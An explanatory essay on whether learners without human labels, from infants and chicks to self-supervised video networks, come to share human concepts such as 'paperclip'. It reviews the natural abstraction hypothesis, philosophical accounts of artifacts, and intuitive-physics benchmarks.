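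Anyone who points to "whatever these clips have in common" includes temper, which the wire recipe omitted, even without thinking of it, because all the clips in the batch are springy. Similarly, according to *Natural Latents*, people can use the general properties of dogs as a concept even though those properties include a genome of about 1.2 gigabytes that few have read and nobody remembers. When people first saw wood cells under a microscope, they concluded that trees are made of cells and went on calling them trees.

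Pointing at a batch of paperclips also picks up incidental features. The clips may share a scratch from a worn roller, a zinc finish and a trace of the same oil. A concept made of everything they share would exclude a good clip from the machine next door, so the batch defines only the output of one machine. That is enough for somebody who only wants paperclips made, but the English word names a broader kind.

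Another reader of the essay used trees to suggest that the kind could come from a further step of the same sort. If only firs grow in a region, people there will have a concept that fits firs and will not recognise an acacia. No single latent works for all individual trees, because two firs have more in common than a fir and an acacia do. But one can treat "fir", "acacia" and "elm" as the parts and look for what these types share. Similarly, "paperclip" might be what the outputs of many different machines have in common.

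It is hard to decide which machines to include. Machines that make Gem clips, triangular clips and hairpins all produce small bent pieces of springy steel wire, while the clam-type clips in the American purchasing description are not bent wire at all. If one includes the hairpins and leaves out the clam clips, the procedure yields a reasonable concept of bent-wire fasteners, but not the concept of a paperclip. Even a batch of 20 clips has about a million subsets, and the members of each have something in common. One reader of the essay gave the example of grey dogs with three legs and asked for a principle that would determine which of these countless latents a learner will acquire, but the essay's discussion has no settled answer.

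Another reader thought the procedure was circular, because one has to know what a dog is before one can collect the dogs. The reply was that two equations can each define one unknown in terms of the other and still have a solution. A clustering program works in a similar way. It assigns each object to the cluster whose average it most resembles, recalculates the averages, and repeats until nothing changes. Usually only a few arrangements are stable. This answers the charge of circularity but, as the reply conceded, does not settle which properties the program should measure. If it measures length and curvature but has no data about paper, it will put clam clips in a different cluster from other paperclips.

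### Whether networks converge

The other support for the hypothesis comes from comparing trained neural networks. Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence that networks contain representations people can interpret, that engineers can combine parts of different networks, and that different networks seem to arrive at similar representations. The evidence from combining networks is weaker than it sounds, because the article they cite for it is about language models adapted for different tasks, and such models often start as copies of the same parent.

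Proponents of this view rely on the *platonic representation hypothesis* to argue that representations are similar across networks. Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed it in 2024. According to this hypothesis, networks trained on different data and for different tasks are converging on one statistical model of the reality behind the data. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things, and images and sentences are supposed to be different shadows of the same world.

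Huh and his colleagues tested this with pictures and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision network represented most similarly. They did the same for the captions with a language network and counted how many of the ten the two lists shared. More capable language models agreed more closely with the vision models. However, the best scores were only around 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, so on average fewer than two of the ten matched. Chance would give about 0.01 with a thousand pictures, so the networks had clearly learned something in common, but the paper left open whether 0.16 should count as strong agreement. Wentworth and Lorell's claim that modern networks "largely converge" is stronger than this figure supports.

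A rising score can also be misleading, because some measures of similarity increase with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. The usual remedy is to shuffle the captions, recalculate the score and subtract the result from the original score. Even a high score would not establish that two networks share any particular concept. Both might place paperclips near staplers because both are office supplies, even if only one network represented paperclips separately.

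The more serious doubt is that the networks may be converging on human categories rather than on the structure of the world. The photographs already reflect those categories, and people wrote the captions about the same things. If photographers and writers divide the world in the same way, networks that learn from their work will come to agree, whether or not the structure of the world supports that division. The networks' similar designs and training methods could also contribute to the agreement. Combining many more datasets would help only up to a point, since satellite pictures and medical scans also come from instruments that people built to look at what interested them.

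People's selection of the training data probably explains little of the agreement between networks on the simplest visual features. Edges occur wherever one object stands in front of another, and nearly any efficient way of encoding images has to represent them, whoever took the pictures. For a category such as "paperclip", human selection might explain all of the agreement. Comparing networks that all learned from human material cannot separate this influence from that of the world's structure, however many networks are compared. Training learners on data that no person selected, such as the view from a camera on a wandering robot, would separate the two. Training networks on unlabelled images is only a partial step towards that test. The 2025 paper on natural latents contains proofs and worked examples but no experiment on a trained network, so it does not provide the test either.

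### Learners with other senses and other goals

*Abstractions are not Natural* objects that learners agree mainly because they are alike. If one learner has a colour camera and another has an otherwise identical black-and-white one, only the first will form a concept of blue. A creature that could only smell would divide the world differently from a sighted one. A tarantula would not acquire our concept of Bulgaria from lectures on Bulgarian history, however many it attended. The essay argues that if the hypothesis holds only for learners with similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical learners learn identical things.

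The essay's best example is a game on a six-by-six grid, where each square is black or white at random. A player moves a cursor around and changes the colour of squares. One player scores for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. If it has to play by a short program, it will need the concept of a top half, whereas with unlimited memory it could list what to do for every square. Another player, with the same view and the same limits, scores for a white border and a black centre. It needs the concepts of border and centre, but not top and bottom. The two players end up with different concepts even though they differ only in their goals.

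According to the main reply to the essay, the learners do need mostly the same surroundings, but they don't need similar senses. People cannot see infrared or radio waves, yet they developed concepts of both once they became capable enough to need them. The learners also don't need similar limits or goals, provided that their goals require general ability and they attain it. On this view, it would count against the hypothesis if capable learners with different goals failed to converge. This makes the hypothesis testable but restricts it to very capable learners, and the office learner, with its one camera and mechanical hand, may not be one of them.

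The reply also explains why capable learners should converge on the same concepts. A learner could do without natural abstractions by simulating everything in detail, which is accurate but takes an enormous amount of computation. It could also use concepts that do not fit the world, which takes little computation but leads to mistakes. On this account, a learner has to use natural abstractions to reason correctly with little computation. A further argument, made in the discussion of *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, is that the available concepts form a discrete set. Goals and senses affect which of them a learner uses, but there is no continuous range of concepts that are almost but not quite "tree", so a rough indication of the right concept is enough to identify it exactly.

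The claim that concepts are discrete would help most with paperclips, but it has the least support of any part of the theory. One reader compared concepts to the settings of an image compression program, where a small change in the aim produces a small change in the result. The reply was that different clustering methods may draw slightly different boundaries but will still find two, three or six clusters in a given set of points, with nothing in between. That is plausible if the points do fall into clumps, but nobody in the discussion examined any small metal objects to see whether they do.

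Other readers pointed to differences among people. Traditional Polynesian navigators steer by tracking an imagined reference island against the stars, and Western anthropologists had great trouble understanding them. American law once gave landowners everything above their land to an indefinite height, and had to change after the aeroplane was invented. Wentworth replies to such objections that the hypothesis is about concepts, not words. One word may stand for different concepts in different contexts, and a legal definition is only a rough attempt to capture a concept that people already have. On this view, the aeroplane showed that the legal definition of land ownership was bad, but didn't change the concept itself.

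That is a fair answer about definitions, since people recognise paperclips easily but define them badly. However, if the defenders can attribute any disagreement between languages or cultures to words, such disagreements no longer test the hypothesis, and researchers have to compare what is inside the learners instead. The navigators are also a harder case than the law, because their concepts themselves seem to differ from those of sailors with charts. Wentworth could say that both groups chose from the same discrete set, but that is difficult to check without a list of what the set contains.

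Philosophers also disagree over whether naturalness belongs to the world or to the mind. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors holds that a natural concept is a region without gaps or dents in a space of perceived similarities, so that anything lying between two green things is also green. Scholz and Vosgerau (2025) object in *Conceptual spaces* that this describes what is convenient for a mind and cannot tell natural kinds from fictional ones. They think natural concepts are those that interaction with the real world reveals. By that standard, agreement between two learners would not show that a concept is natural, since learners with the same limits might settle on the same convenient fiction. Someone who only wants a machine to make paperclips needs it to share their concept of a paperclip, whether or not that concept is natural.

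The squares in the grid game are black or white at random, so nothing in the grid itself makes the top half belong together. A commenter on *Abstractions are not Natural* observed that "top half" exists only in the player's goal. But if both players used the same grid, each would have to predict the other's moves, so the player that cared about the border would also need the concept of a top half. Wentworth accepts the general point that a concept that is not otherwise natural can become natural when influential agents use it.

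An office is a shared grid in this sense. A learner watching people there would see them reach for Gem clips, triangular clips and clam clips on the same occasions, and pass over the hairpins. Grouping the clips together and leaving out the hairpins would help it predict what people pick up next. Length, curvature and metal did not supply that grouping. The structure of the world may therefore provide the concept of a paperclip, but only in a world where people already use paperclips.

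## The view that human purposes make a thing a paperclip

The office learner could group Gem clips with clam clips only by watching people, which suggests that what makes something a paperclip may not be a physical property of the metal. Suppose two pieces of steel wire match atom for atom. One was made in a stationery factory, and the other is a scrap of fencing that a lorry accidentally crushed into the same double loop. According to the third position in the dispute, only the factory wire is a paperclip, because only that wire exists to hold paper. If so, studying their shape and material could not show which wire is the paperclip, because the wires do not differ in either.

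A purpose also explains features that a physical description can only list. Kelemen and Carey (2007), in *The Essence of Artifacts*, use the example of a coffee mug. It has a bottom but no top, and stays comfortable to hold when hot, because its designer wanted people to drink from it. It can also hold pencils, but it wasn't made for that purpose. They call reasoning from an object's intended function the design stance. In their view, intended function plays the same role in our thinking about artefacts as hidden essences, such as genes, play in our thinking about tigers. Purpose similarly explains the temper of a paperclip. The wire recipe omitted it, but anyone who knows that a clip has to grip paper can work out that the wire must be springy.

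### Staples, figurines and straightened clips

One participant in the exchange asked whether a staple is a paperclip, since it too is a thin piece of shaped metal that people design and use to hold sheets of paper together. The participant also asked about a one-pound figurine of a paperclip, and whether it would matter if somebody used it to keep a stack of papers together. A straightened clip and the crushed fencing are also hard cases.

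On the simplest account, a paperclip is anything that holds a few sheets of paper together. This includes a staple, a piece of fencing used to hold papers and a figurine sitting on a stack of them, but excludes a clip straightened to press a router's reset button. A stricter account counts only things made to hold paper, which excludes the figurine but still includes the staple. One could add that a paperclip must not pierce the paper, but binder clips would still qualify, and most people don't call those paperclips.

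The psychologist Paul Bloom argued in 1996 that the maker's intention matters more than the object's function. *Artifacts and Original Intent* (Barrett, Laurence and Margolis, 2008) sets out his reasons. Someone who intends to make a seat for one person could be making either a chair or a stool, and someone could make a chair purely for display in a museum. On Bloom's account, a thing is a chair if its maker meant it to be a chair, whatever its intended use, and its shape and function are only evidence of what the maker meant. This explains why a broken clock is still a clock and why a tree whose shadow tells the time is not one.

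In *Realism and Human Kinds* (2003), the philosopher Amie Thomasson links artefacts to their makers' beliefs as well as their intentions. As Kathrin Koslicki summarises the account, a paperclip is the product of a largely successful intention to make one. The maker must also have a substantive idea of what paperclips are, and it must largely match the idea that earlier makers had, if there were any. Someone who copies a paperclip without knowing about paper intends to make another thing of the same kind. That seems to be enough for Bloom, but the copyist may lack the understanding that Thomasson requires.

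Daniel Dennett, who coined the phrase "the design stance", holds that users decide what an artefact is, rather than its maker, and that the inventor is "just another user".

| Object | Holds paper now | Someone made it to hold paper | Bloom | Thomasson | Dennett |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staple in use | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Figurine on a shelf | no | no | no | no | no |
| Figurine on a stack of papers | yes | no | no | no | no |
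| Straightened clip | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Crushed fencing in use on paper | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Copy by someone who knows only the shape, in use on paper | yes | no | yes | doubtful | yes |

These answers are inferences from the general accounts. Those for Dennett assume that people treat staples as staples and the figurine as a paperweight. Bloom's account agrees best with ordinary usage, but it does so by defining a paperclip as something its maker intended to be a paperclip. On this account, a learner would have to find out what the makers intended to learn what paperclips are.

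The copyist resembles a machine that bends wire according to the corrected recipe. If the machine has no intentions of its own, the relevant intention is presumably its designer's, as in an ordinary factory, where nobody thinks about each clip. If the machine does have intentions but no idea of paper, Thomasson's account makes it doubtful that it would be making paperclips, even with a perfect physical description of them.

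People who call something "a paperclip" are not always classifying it as one, which complicates the case of the figurine. Bloom and Markson, in *Intention and analogy in children's naming of pictorial representations*, considered why children call a statue of a clothespin "a clothespin". The children might be going by shape alone, or they might extend an object's name to anything that represents the object. Kelemen and Carey report that three- and four-year-olds named their own drawings by what they had meant to draw, even when the drawings could have shown either a lollipop or a balloon. A person could therefore call the figurine a paperclip while knowing that it is a statue.

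People pointed at gold for centuries without knowing what makes it gold. Thomasson also argues that makers are protected against some errors of this sort about their own kinds of artefact, and that reference to such kinds cannot always be purely causal. On this view, pointing to a batch of clips and meaning "whatever these have in common" may work only because somebody, such as the maker, already had an idea of what they were.

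Koslicki (2018) objects in *Artifacts* that accounts like Thomasson's exaggerate the power of human intentions. A lump of wax does not become a paperclip just because its maker hoped it would. Thomasson allows for this by requiring the intention to be largely successful, but success in making a paperclip depends on shape and material. The maker's purpose can therefore be at most one condition for being a paperclip, alongside physical ones.

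### What people call things

In 2000 Susan Gelman and Paul Bloom ran an experiment that resembles the case of the two wires. They described how objects with familiar shapes had come about, and varied whether somebody had made them on purpose. In one story, a newspaper ended up in the shape of a hat. As Barrett and colleagues report, even three-year-olds were more likely to say "hat" if the folding was deliberate and "paper" if it was an accident. The shape was the same in both versions, so the account of its origin must have affected the name. In *Artifacts and essentialism* (2013), Gelman argued that people's concepts of individual artefacts include their history. But the children may have followed a simpler rule, that names like "hat" are for things people make on purpose, without considering what the maker wanted the hat for.

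Matan and Carey (2001), in *Developmental changes within the core of artifact concepts*, tested the role of purpose more directly. In one of their stories, one person makes an object for tea and another uses it to water flowers, and participants are asked whether it is a teapot or a watering can. Sixteen adults named the object by its original purpose about 80% of the time. Six-year-olds answered much as adults did, but four-year-olds did not. The order in which the story mentioned the two uses affected the four-year-olds' answers, and they almost never gave the object's origin as their reason. Many of the four-year-olds had trouble remembering who had made the object and what for.

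Children take account of makers at three in one experiment but only at six in the other. But the two experiments tested different things. A child can accept that an object's maker has the right to name it without thinking that the maker's purpose settles its kind. Children's answers also depend on the stories they are told. In a 1999 experiment by Kelemen, somebody made a tool for squeezing lemons and somebody else used it to pick up snails. Four- and five-year-olds said it was for squeezing lemons about as reliably as adults did. When she repeated this with real objects, five-year-olds chose the original purpose 72% of the time and three-year-olds answered at chance. Kelemen and Carey conclude that the design stance develops gradually, mostly between the ages of four and six.

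Adults also disagree with one another, which is a more serious problem for the view that an object's original purpose determines what it is. Barrett and colleagues tested whether earlier results depended on growing up among mass-produced goods. They compared 108 British students with 24 Shuar adults, who live in hunting and farming villages in the Ecuadorian Amazon and still make many of their tools by hand. In one story, a man makes an object out of string to catch fish and loses it in a river. Another man finds it and hangs it between two trees to rest in. The Shuar chose the original category 73.6% of the time and the students 62.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Answers changed little when the finder's whole community used such objects the way he did.

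Both groups favoured the original purpose overall, but the students' preference was fragile. The final question always named the two categories in the same order, for example "a fishing net or a hammock". The students chose the original category 69.3% of the time when it came first, but only 51.0% of the time, close to chance, when it came second. Nearly half the students (51 of 108) chose the original category in half of their stories or fewer. Barrett and colleagues suggest that people may have different stable habits of classifying artefacts, or that forcing a choice between two names exaggerates a slight preference.

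Barbara Malt and Eric Johnson varied function and appearance instead of history. *Does Function Provide a Core for Artifact Concepts?* (Malt and Johnson, 1989) describes two of the experiments in their best-known report, from 1992. In the first, 40 people rated objects from twelve categories on a scale from 1 (definitely not a member) to 7 (definitely a member). Some objects had the usual function but strange features. For the category "sweater", the strange object was a rubber garment with buckles across the back and sleeves ending in gloves, worn over a shirt for extra warmth. The strange objects averaged 4.35, compared with 6.58 for ordinary ones, and five of the twelve fell below the midpoint, so having the right function was not enough to make an object a member of the category.

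In the second experiment, 56 people rated objects that looked normal but had other functions. One was wedge-shaped, with a sail, an anchor and wooden sides, but it collected marine life under sterile conditions and could never carry anyone. Objects that could not serve the usual function averaged 4.14, and seven of the twelve were above the midpoint. Malt and Johnson concluded that the usual function is not strictly necessary either. That evidence is weaker, because a rating of 4 meant "can't decide", so an average of 4.14 barely supports counting these objects as members of the category.

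The 1992 report also described a rubber sphere with a large suction cup, which a team of dolphins pulled through the water. Participants did not judge it to be a boat, even though it was made to carry people. Kelemen and Carey reply that people look for the best explanation of everything they know about an object, and that these participants probably did not believe anyone would design a boat that way. This is plausible in the dolphin case, but it makes the theory hard to test, because a defender can attribute any conflicting answer to disbelief in the story. The crewless collecting vessel is a problem only for accounts that define objects by function. It fits Bloom's account, since somebody could well have meant it to be a boat.

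In *How Children And Adults Name Broken Objects* (2002), ten-year-olds and adults were more willing to call an object by its category's name if it had broken than if its design seemed to prevent it from working. Younger children did not show this preference in the first two of the four studies. Adults would probably still call a straightened clip a paperclip, though a ruined one, but would probably not use the name for a straight piece of wire sold as a paperclip.

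The experimenters told participants who had made each object and why. Outside the laboratory, people usually have to infer this from the object. Fong (2024) gives the example of a J-shaped artefact, which we call a hook because we assume it is for holding or carrying something. The inference is usually safe, because accidents hardly ever produce objects shaped like paperclips. If history matters, the two identical wires show that shape and material cannot logically settle what is a paperclip, but a learner would almost never meet such a pair. Purpose matters more in practice for everyday objects such as clam clips and hairpins.

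### Whether a learner could discover purposes

The main reply to the third position is that purposes are facts about the world, so a learner that models people could discover them. The office learner already has a reason to group the clips people reach for on the same occasions. If it also assumes that people want their pages to stay together, it can predict that they will be annoyed when a clip slips off.

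Human infants make similar inferences very early. Kelemen and Carey describe experiments in which infants attribute goals to things based on how they move, and note that these patterns of movement can be specified entirely in terms of space and time. Video contains that information, so a de novo learner could in principle use it. By age two, children who have seen an adult use a new tool just once treat it as being for that task and avoid using it for others. But Kelemen and Carey think infants may be born with some of the machinery for recognizing goals, which a de novo learner would have to develop from experience.

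It is also easier to see what people use an object for than to find out why somebody made it. In Kelemen and Carey's account, children first think that an object is for whatever its user wants at the time. They then think it has one lasting function, and only later connect that function with a designer. The office learner sees people using clips every day but never sees the factory. It could easily learn a category of things that people use to hold paper, which would include the crushed fencing once someone used it that way. To learn a category of things made to hold paper, it would need evidence about manufacture, or at least about how people treat objects used for jobs they were not made for.

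According to this reply, as in the third position, human purposes help determine what is a paperclip. The two differ only over whether a learner can discover those purposes. According to the reply, it can if it has data about human behaviour, and it doesn't need to start with human concepts.

### A learner with goals of its own

A learner may also form concepts of use because it has things to do. The psychologist James Gibson used the term *affordances* for the actions that an object makes possible for a particular creature. A chair affords sitting to an adult but climbing to a toddler. Kelemen and Carey report that children between one and three already consider shape, rigidity and length when they choose a tool for pushing, pulling or crushing.

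The purpose for which an object is made need not be human. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Betty, a New Caledonian crow that bent a straight piece of wire into a hook and used it to lift something. Betty shaped wire for a purpose, as a paperclip manufacturer does, but her purpose had nothing to do with paper.

In the best-known artificial example, from 2019, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in an arena with walls, ramps and movable boxes. The hiders scored points when the seekers could not see them, and the seekers scored points when they could see a hider. Neither side got points for using objects. Over many millions of rounds, the hiders learned to block doorways with boxes and lock the boxes in place. The seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps away first. Later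 the seekers learned to stand on a box and ride it.

Nobody had told the agents what a box is or what it is for, but the simulator gave them each visible box's position, speed and size as a separate set of numbers, so they did not have to find the boxes in raw images. Their behaviour also does not prove that they represented barriers as a kind of thing. However, their earlier training helped in three of the five new tasks that Baker and colleagues gave them, which is some evidence that they had learned something reusable.

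The agents did not learn the ordinary human concept of a box. The boxes in the game were solid blocks, so no agent could put anything inside one. A hider could learn that a box blocks a doorway, and a seeker could learn to ride on one, but neither could learn that a box is a container, which is the main thing English speakers expect a box to be (although languages divide up containers in different ways). To acquire the human concept, an agent would need boxes that open and some reason to keep things in them. Similarly, a learner with a mechanical hand but no papers to hold together might find that paperclips are good for hooking small rings out of narrow gaps.

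Such a learner could understand human purposes very well without sharing human categories. A butcher who is not Jewish can learn which meat counts as kosher, which depends partly on how the animal was slaughtered, and ignore the distinction when he cooks for himself. Similarly, the office learner might predict perfectly which objects people will reach for when they have loose pages, but plan its own actions using a category of stiff little hooks. The human category would then exist in the machine only as part of its model of people. An engineer who looked for "paperclip" among the categories the machine uses in its own work would find one that includes hairpins and leaves out clam clips.

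## Whether unlabelled experience yields objects

To form a category of stiff little hooks, the office learner must already treat each hook as one thing, separate from the desk under it. The mathematics of natural latents gives it a reason to do so, because a few numbers are enough to predict where every part of a rigid clip will be. But a camera supplies only a grid of coloured dots, and a sudden change of colour may be the edge of a clip, the edge of a shadow or a line printed on the paper. Researchers have tested infants, newly hatched chicks and neural networks to see whether learners without words come to treat what they see as lasting, separate objects.

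### What infants treat as one thing

An adult can find the outline of a cup by recognizing it as a cup. Infants lack models of most kinds of object, as the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke noted in *Principles of Object Perception* (1990), so they must find the outline another way. She proposed that they rely on four principles that reflect how physical bodies move. *Cohesion* means that the parts of a body stay connected as it moves. *Boundedness* means that two bodies do not fuse when they touch. *Rigidity* means that a body keeps its size and shape. *No action at a distance* means that one body changes another's motion only by touching it. Spelke and her colleagues later stressed *continuity*, which *Early knowledge of object motion* (1994) defines as tracing "exactly one connected path over space and time", so a body cannot vanish from one place and turn up in another.

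A paperclip lying on a desk meets all these criteria, as do a hairpin and a pebble, because the criteria concern only space, time and contact. A paperclip in use is less clear, because the clip and the sheets it grips move as one connected mass. By cohesion and rigidity, they form a single body until someone pulls the clip off. A shadow is not a body. Van de Walle and colleagues (1998) point out that shadows break three of the principles, including continuity, and report that infants wrongly expect shadows to behave like solid objects.

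A four-month-old can't say what she sees, so psychologists measure how long she looks. Infants look longer at new things than at familiar ones. An experimenter repeats one event until the infant's looking time falls to a preset level, then shows her two others. If she looks longer at one of them, she probably finds it less like the repeated event. Kellman and Spelke (1983) used a rod that moved from side to side behind a block, with only its ends visible. Once the block was gone, four-month-olds looked longer at two short rods with a gap between them than at one long rod, which suggests they had taken the two ends for parts of one thing. Movement mattered more than appearance. Spelke, Breinlinger and colleagues (1993) report in *Gestalt relations and object perception* that young infants do not seem to use similarity or neat shape to tell where one of two touching objects ends.

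A variant called *violation of expectation* compares a possible event with an impossible one. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung backwards like a drawbridge towards a box. The infants looked longer when the screen seemed to pass through the box than when it stopped against it. This suggests that they thought the box was still there after the screen had hidden it.

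Cohesion also affects what infants do. Cheries, Mitroff and colleagues (2008) showed 10- and 12-month-olds crackers going into two containers. The infants usually crawled to the container with more cracker, but if they had seen one of the crackers break in half, they no longer chose reliably.

A long look indicates that an infant tells two events apart, but not why. She may just prefer the one with more movement, so experimenters run control conditions. The infants' age also makes the results harder to interpret. Kellman and Spelke were arguing against the psychologist Jean Piaget, who held that infants learn to perceive objects over two years by acting on things. A four-month-old has handled little, but if she is awake for ten hours a day, she has had more than a thousand hours of visual experience. When Alan Slater and colleagues showed newborns a rod and block in 1990, the newborns looked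 longer at the complete rod, the opposite of the four-month-olds' result. Infants may learn to join the visible ends, or their brains may need time to mature. Separating these explanations would require controlling everything a baby sees from birth.

### Chicks raised with one object

Experimenters can control what a chick sees as it grows up. Justin Wood's laboratory uses chicks because they can walk on their first day and need no parent, whereas young primates, rats and pigeons need a parent, and nobody can control what the parent shows them (Wood and Wood, 2015, *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition*). Each chick grows up in a chamber where the only objects are images on screens. Chicks *imprint*, which means they stay close to the first conspicuous moving thing they see. To test whether a chick recognises that object, the experimenter can show it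 on one screen and a different object on another, while a computer records where the chick spends its time.

In a 2013 experiment, Wood raised chicks with one virtual object that turned through a small range of angles. The chicks could still recognize it from angles they had never seen. When an object's views changed abruptly instead of smoothly, chicks became worse at telling it from other objects and at recognizing it from new angles. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features of Objects* (2024), Wood and Wood raised some chicks with a solid-looking object and others with a line drawing of one. Only the chicks that had seen surfaces learned to recognize their object.

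Some expectations seem not to come from experience. In 2024 Wood, Spelke and others described chicks raised in a virtual world where objects jumped to another place whenever they were out of view. The chicks saw thousands of these jumps, yet they searched for hidden objects just as other chicks do. However, according to *Thinking chickens* (Marino, 2017), chicks can choose the screen that hides a ball they have imprinted on, but are not as good at using a ball's direction of motion to predict where it will come to rest.

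Chicks probably evolved to expect hidden things to persist, and a machine with random initial settings doesn't start with that expectation. So the chicks show that a creature can represent bodies without words, but not that raw data are enough to learn to do so. Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, tested the data separately by rebuilding the chicks' chambers in a video-game engine, recording what an agent moving around in them would see, and training neural networks on the recordings. The networks developed a similar ability to recognize the object from new angles. This is good evidence that such data can teach a network to recognize objects, but not that they can teach it to expect hidden objects to persist.

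### How a network learns without labels

In self-supervised learning, a network trains without labels and the correct answers come from the data itself. In one method, a program cuts two pieces out of a picture and slightly alters their colours. The network turns each piece into a list of numbers, called its representation, and training adjusts the network to make the two lists more alike. A network could do this perfectly by producing the same list for every picture, so the training procedure also has to prevent that. With video, two successive frames can replace the two pieces.

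Another method hides part of the input and trains the network to fill it in. VideoMAE, for example, fills in missing pixels. V-JEPA, a family of video networks from Meta, instead predicts the representation of the missing part, so it can ignore unpredictable details such as the exact movement of leaves. An encoder f represents the visible part of a short clip, and a predictor p uses the result to estimate a representation of the hidden part. A second encoder, f̄, supplies the target. Training reduces

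‖ p(f(visible part)) − f̄(hidden part) ‖₁,

which adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and target numbers. The settings of f̄ are a slowly moving average of those of f, which helps to prevent the network from giving the same answer for everything. Nothing in the procedure mentions objects. If the network comes to represent them, the reason is presumably that objects make the hidden part easier to predict.

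Slot-based models, by contrast, build in the assumption that a scene consists of separate things. In the version Francesco Locatello and colleagues published in 2020, the designer fixes the number of slots, each of which is a list of numbers that starts out random. The network divides a picture into patches, scores how well each patch matches each slot, and converts each patch's scores into shares that add up to 1. With two slots, for example, a patch that scores 2 for one and 0 for the other has shares of e²/(e² + 1) ≈ 0.88 and 1/(e² + 1) ≈ 0.12. The network updates each slot from the patches in which it has a large share, then repeats the scoring and updating a few times. Finally, it redraws the whole picture from the slots, and training reduces the difference from the original.

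Each slot holds limited information, so in a simple scene the easiest solution is often to give each block its own slot. Photographs are harder, because slots may follow patches of colour instead of things. Video versions carry the slots from frame to frame. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) therefore counts slot models among those that build in or train for the persistence of hidden objects. A slot model that finds bodies is weaker evidence about raw data than a general network that does so, because the slot model is already designed to divide a scene into a few separate things.

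### Detectors in unlabelled pictures

The best-known early example of a category learned without labels came from Google in 2012. Quoc Le and colleagues took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and spent three days training a network on these frames. The network had about a billion connections. They tested its units one by one on labelled pictures. The best unit for faces was right 81.7% of the time, whereas always answering "not a face" would have been right 64.8%. The best units for cats and human bodies were right about 75% of the time.

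The researchers needed labelled images of cats to find the network's cat unit. The unit may also have formed because so many people film cats. And a unit that responds to a picture containing cats doesn't necessarily represent each cat as a separate body.

Cameras worn by children supply less carefully chosen data. The SAYCam recordings contain 472 hours of video from three children between 6 and 32 months old. Orhan, Gupta and Lake (2020), in *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*, trained networks on this video without labels. With the networks then kept fixed, a weighted sum of their outputs could distinguish common things in the child's surroundings with high accuracy. Orhan and Lake (2024), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, used general-purpose designs with no special provision for objects. Across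 a range of tests, the best networks trained on one child's video did about 70% as well as a strong network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by category.

So a child's view contains enough information to support everyday categories. However, researchers had to use labelled examples to fit each weighted sum. The experiments therefore show that labels make it easy to find a boundary between categories in the network's representations, but not whether the network had already separated the categories without them.

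### Testing networks on impossible events

Video allows a test that needs no category labels. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) applied the violation-of-expectation method to V-JEPA. They gave it the first frames of a clip and measured "surprise", the error in its prediction of the later frames. The network passed a trial if its error was larger for an impossible video than for a matching possible one, so guessing would score 50%.

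V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-made scenes, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. Untrained networks scored close to chance on these tests. On private test videos from IntPhys, V-JEPA did at least as well as people recruited online on every property tested. A smaller version trained on only 128 hours of unique video still scored over 70%. Garrido and colleagues concluded that a learner does not need inborn knowledge of objects to acquire this kind of understanding. The findings on chicks are consistent with this conclusion, since evolution may have given chicks what a network can learn.

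The results varied a good deal by property. A version trained on tutorial videos scored 85.7% for object permanence on IntPhys, compared with 51.4% for untrained networks. But on GRASP it did not reliably beat untrained networks for colour constancy, collision or solidity (the principle that one body can't pass through another). For every network they compared, the researchers chose the number of visible frames that gave the best score for each property.

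Some of the same researchers soon built a harder test. IntPhys 2, which Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) describe in *IntPhys 2*, has realistic scenery and longer periods in which objects are out of sight, and in some videos the camera moves. It comes in sets of four videos. In one set, a ball either carries straight on or changes direction, on a path with or without a brick in the way. Carrying straight on is possible without the brick and impossible with it, so a network cannot pass by favouring one kind of motion. These are the percentages of correct answers on the main videos:

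| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 |
| Cosmos | 85.4 | 49.4 |
| VideoMAE v2 | 59.4 | 53.8 |
| People | not in this comparison | 96.4 |
| Guessing | 50 | 50 |

Even the 57.5% score slightly overstates V-JEPA 2's performance, because Bordes and colleagues tried about a dozen settings for most networks and kept the best. On a separate set of videos, with the settings fixed in advance, V-JEPA 2 scored 56.4% and people scored 92.4%.

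Training on video from a child's point of view did not help. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained a V-JEPA network on SAYCam, a collection of such video, and it scored 50% on IntPhys 2. V-JEPA 2, which had trained on more than a million hours of video, scored only 52% in their version of the test. They suggest that learners may also need a record of their own movements and actions, which is close to Piaget's view. But SAYCam is a small sample of what a child sees, so the experiment does not rule out learning from vision alone.

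### What the error measures

The scores also depend on the assumption that a larger error means the network has registered something impossible. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, tested this with a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a hole. The ball cannot pass through the platform or stop over the hole. In both cases, V-JEPA 2's average error was higher when the ball stopped than when it kept falling, so the network seemed to respond to the motion rather than to whether it was possible. The three researchers work at secondary schools, and the result deserves some caution until a larger group repeats it.

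In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) trained a V-JEPA network on BabyView, a larger collection of children's head-camera video. They compared the network's error over the whole picture with its error where the impossible event was visible. Early in training, the two measures disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs of videos. The whole-picture measure was right on 66 pairs and the local one on 71, so neither did better than chance. By the end of training, the measures agreed much more often, but accuracy had improved only modestly.

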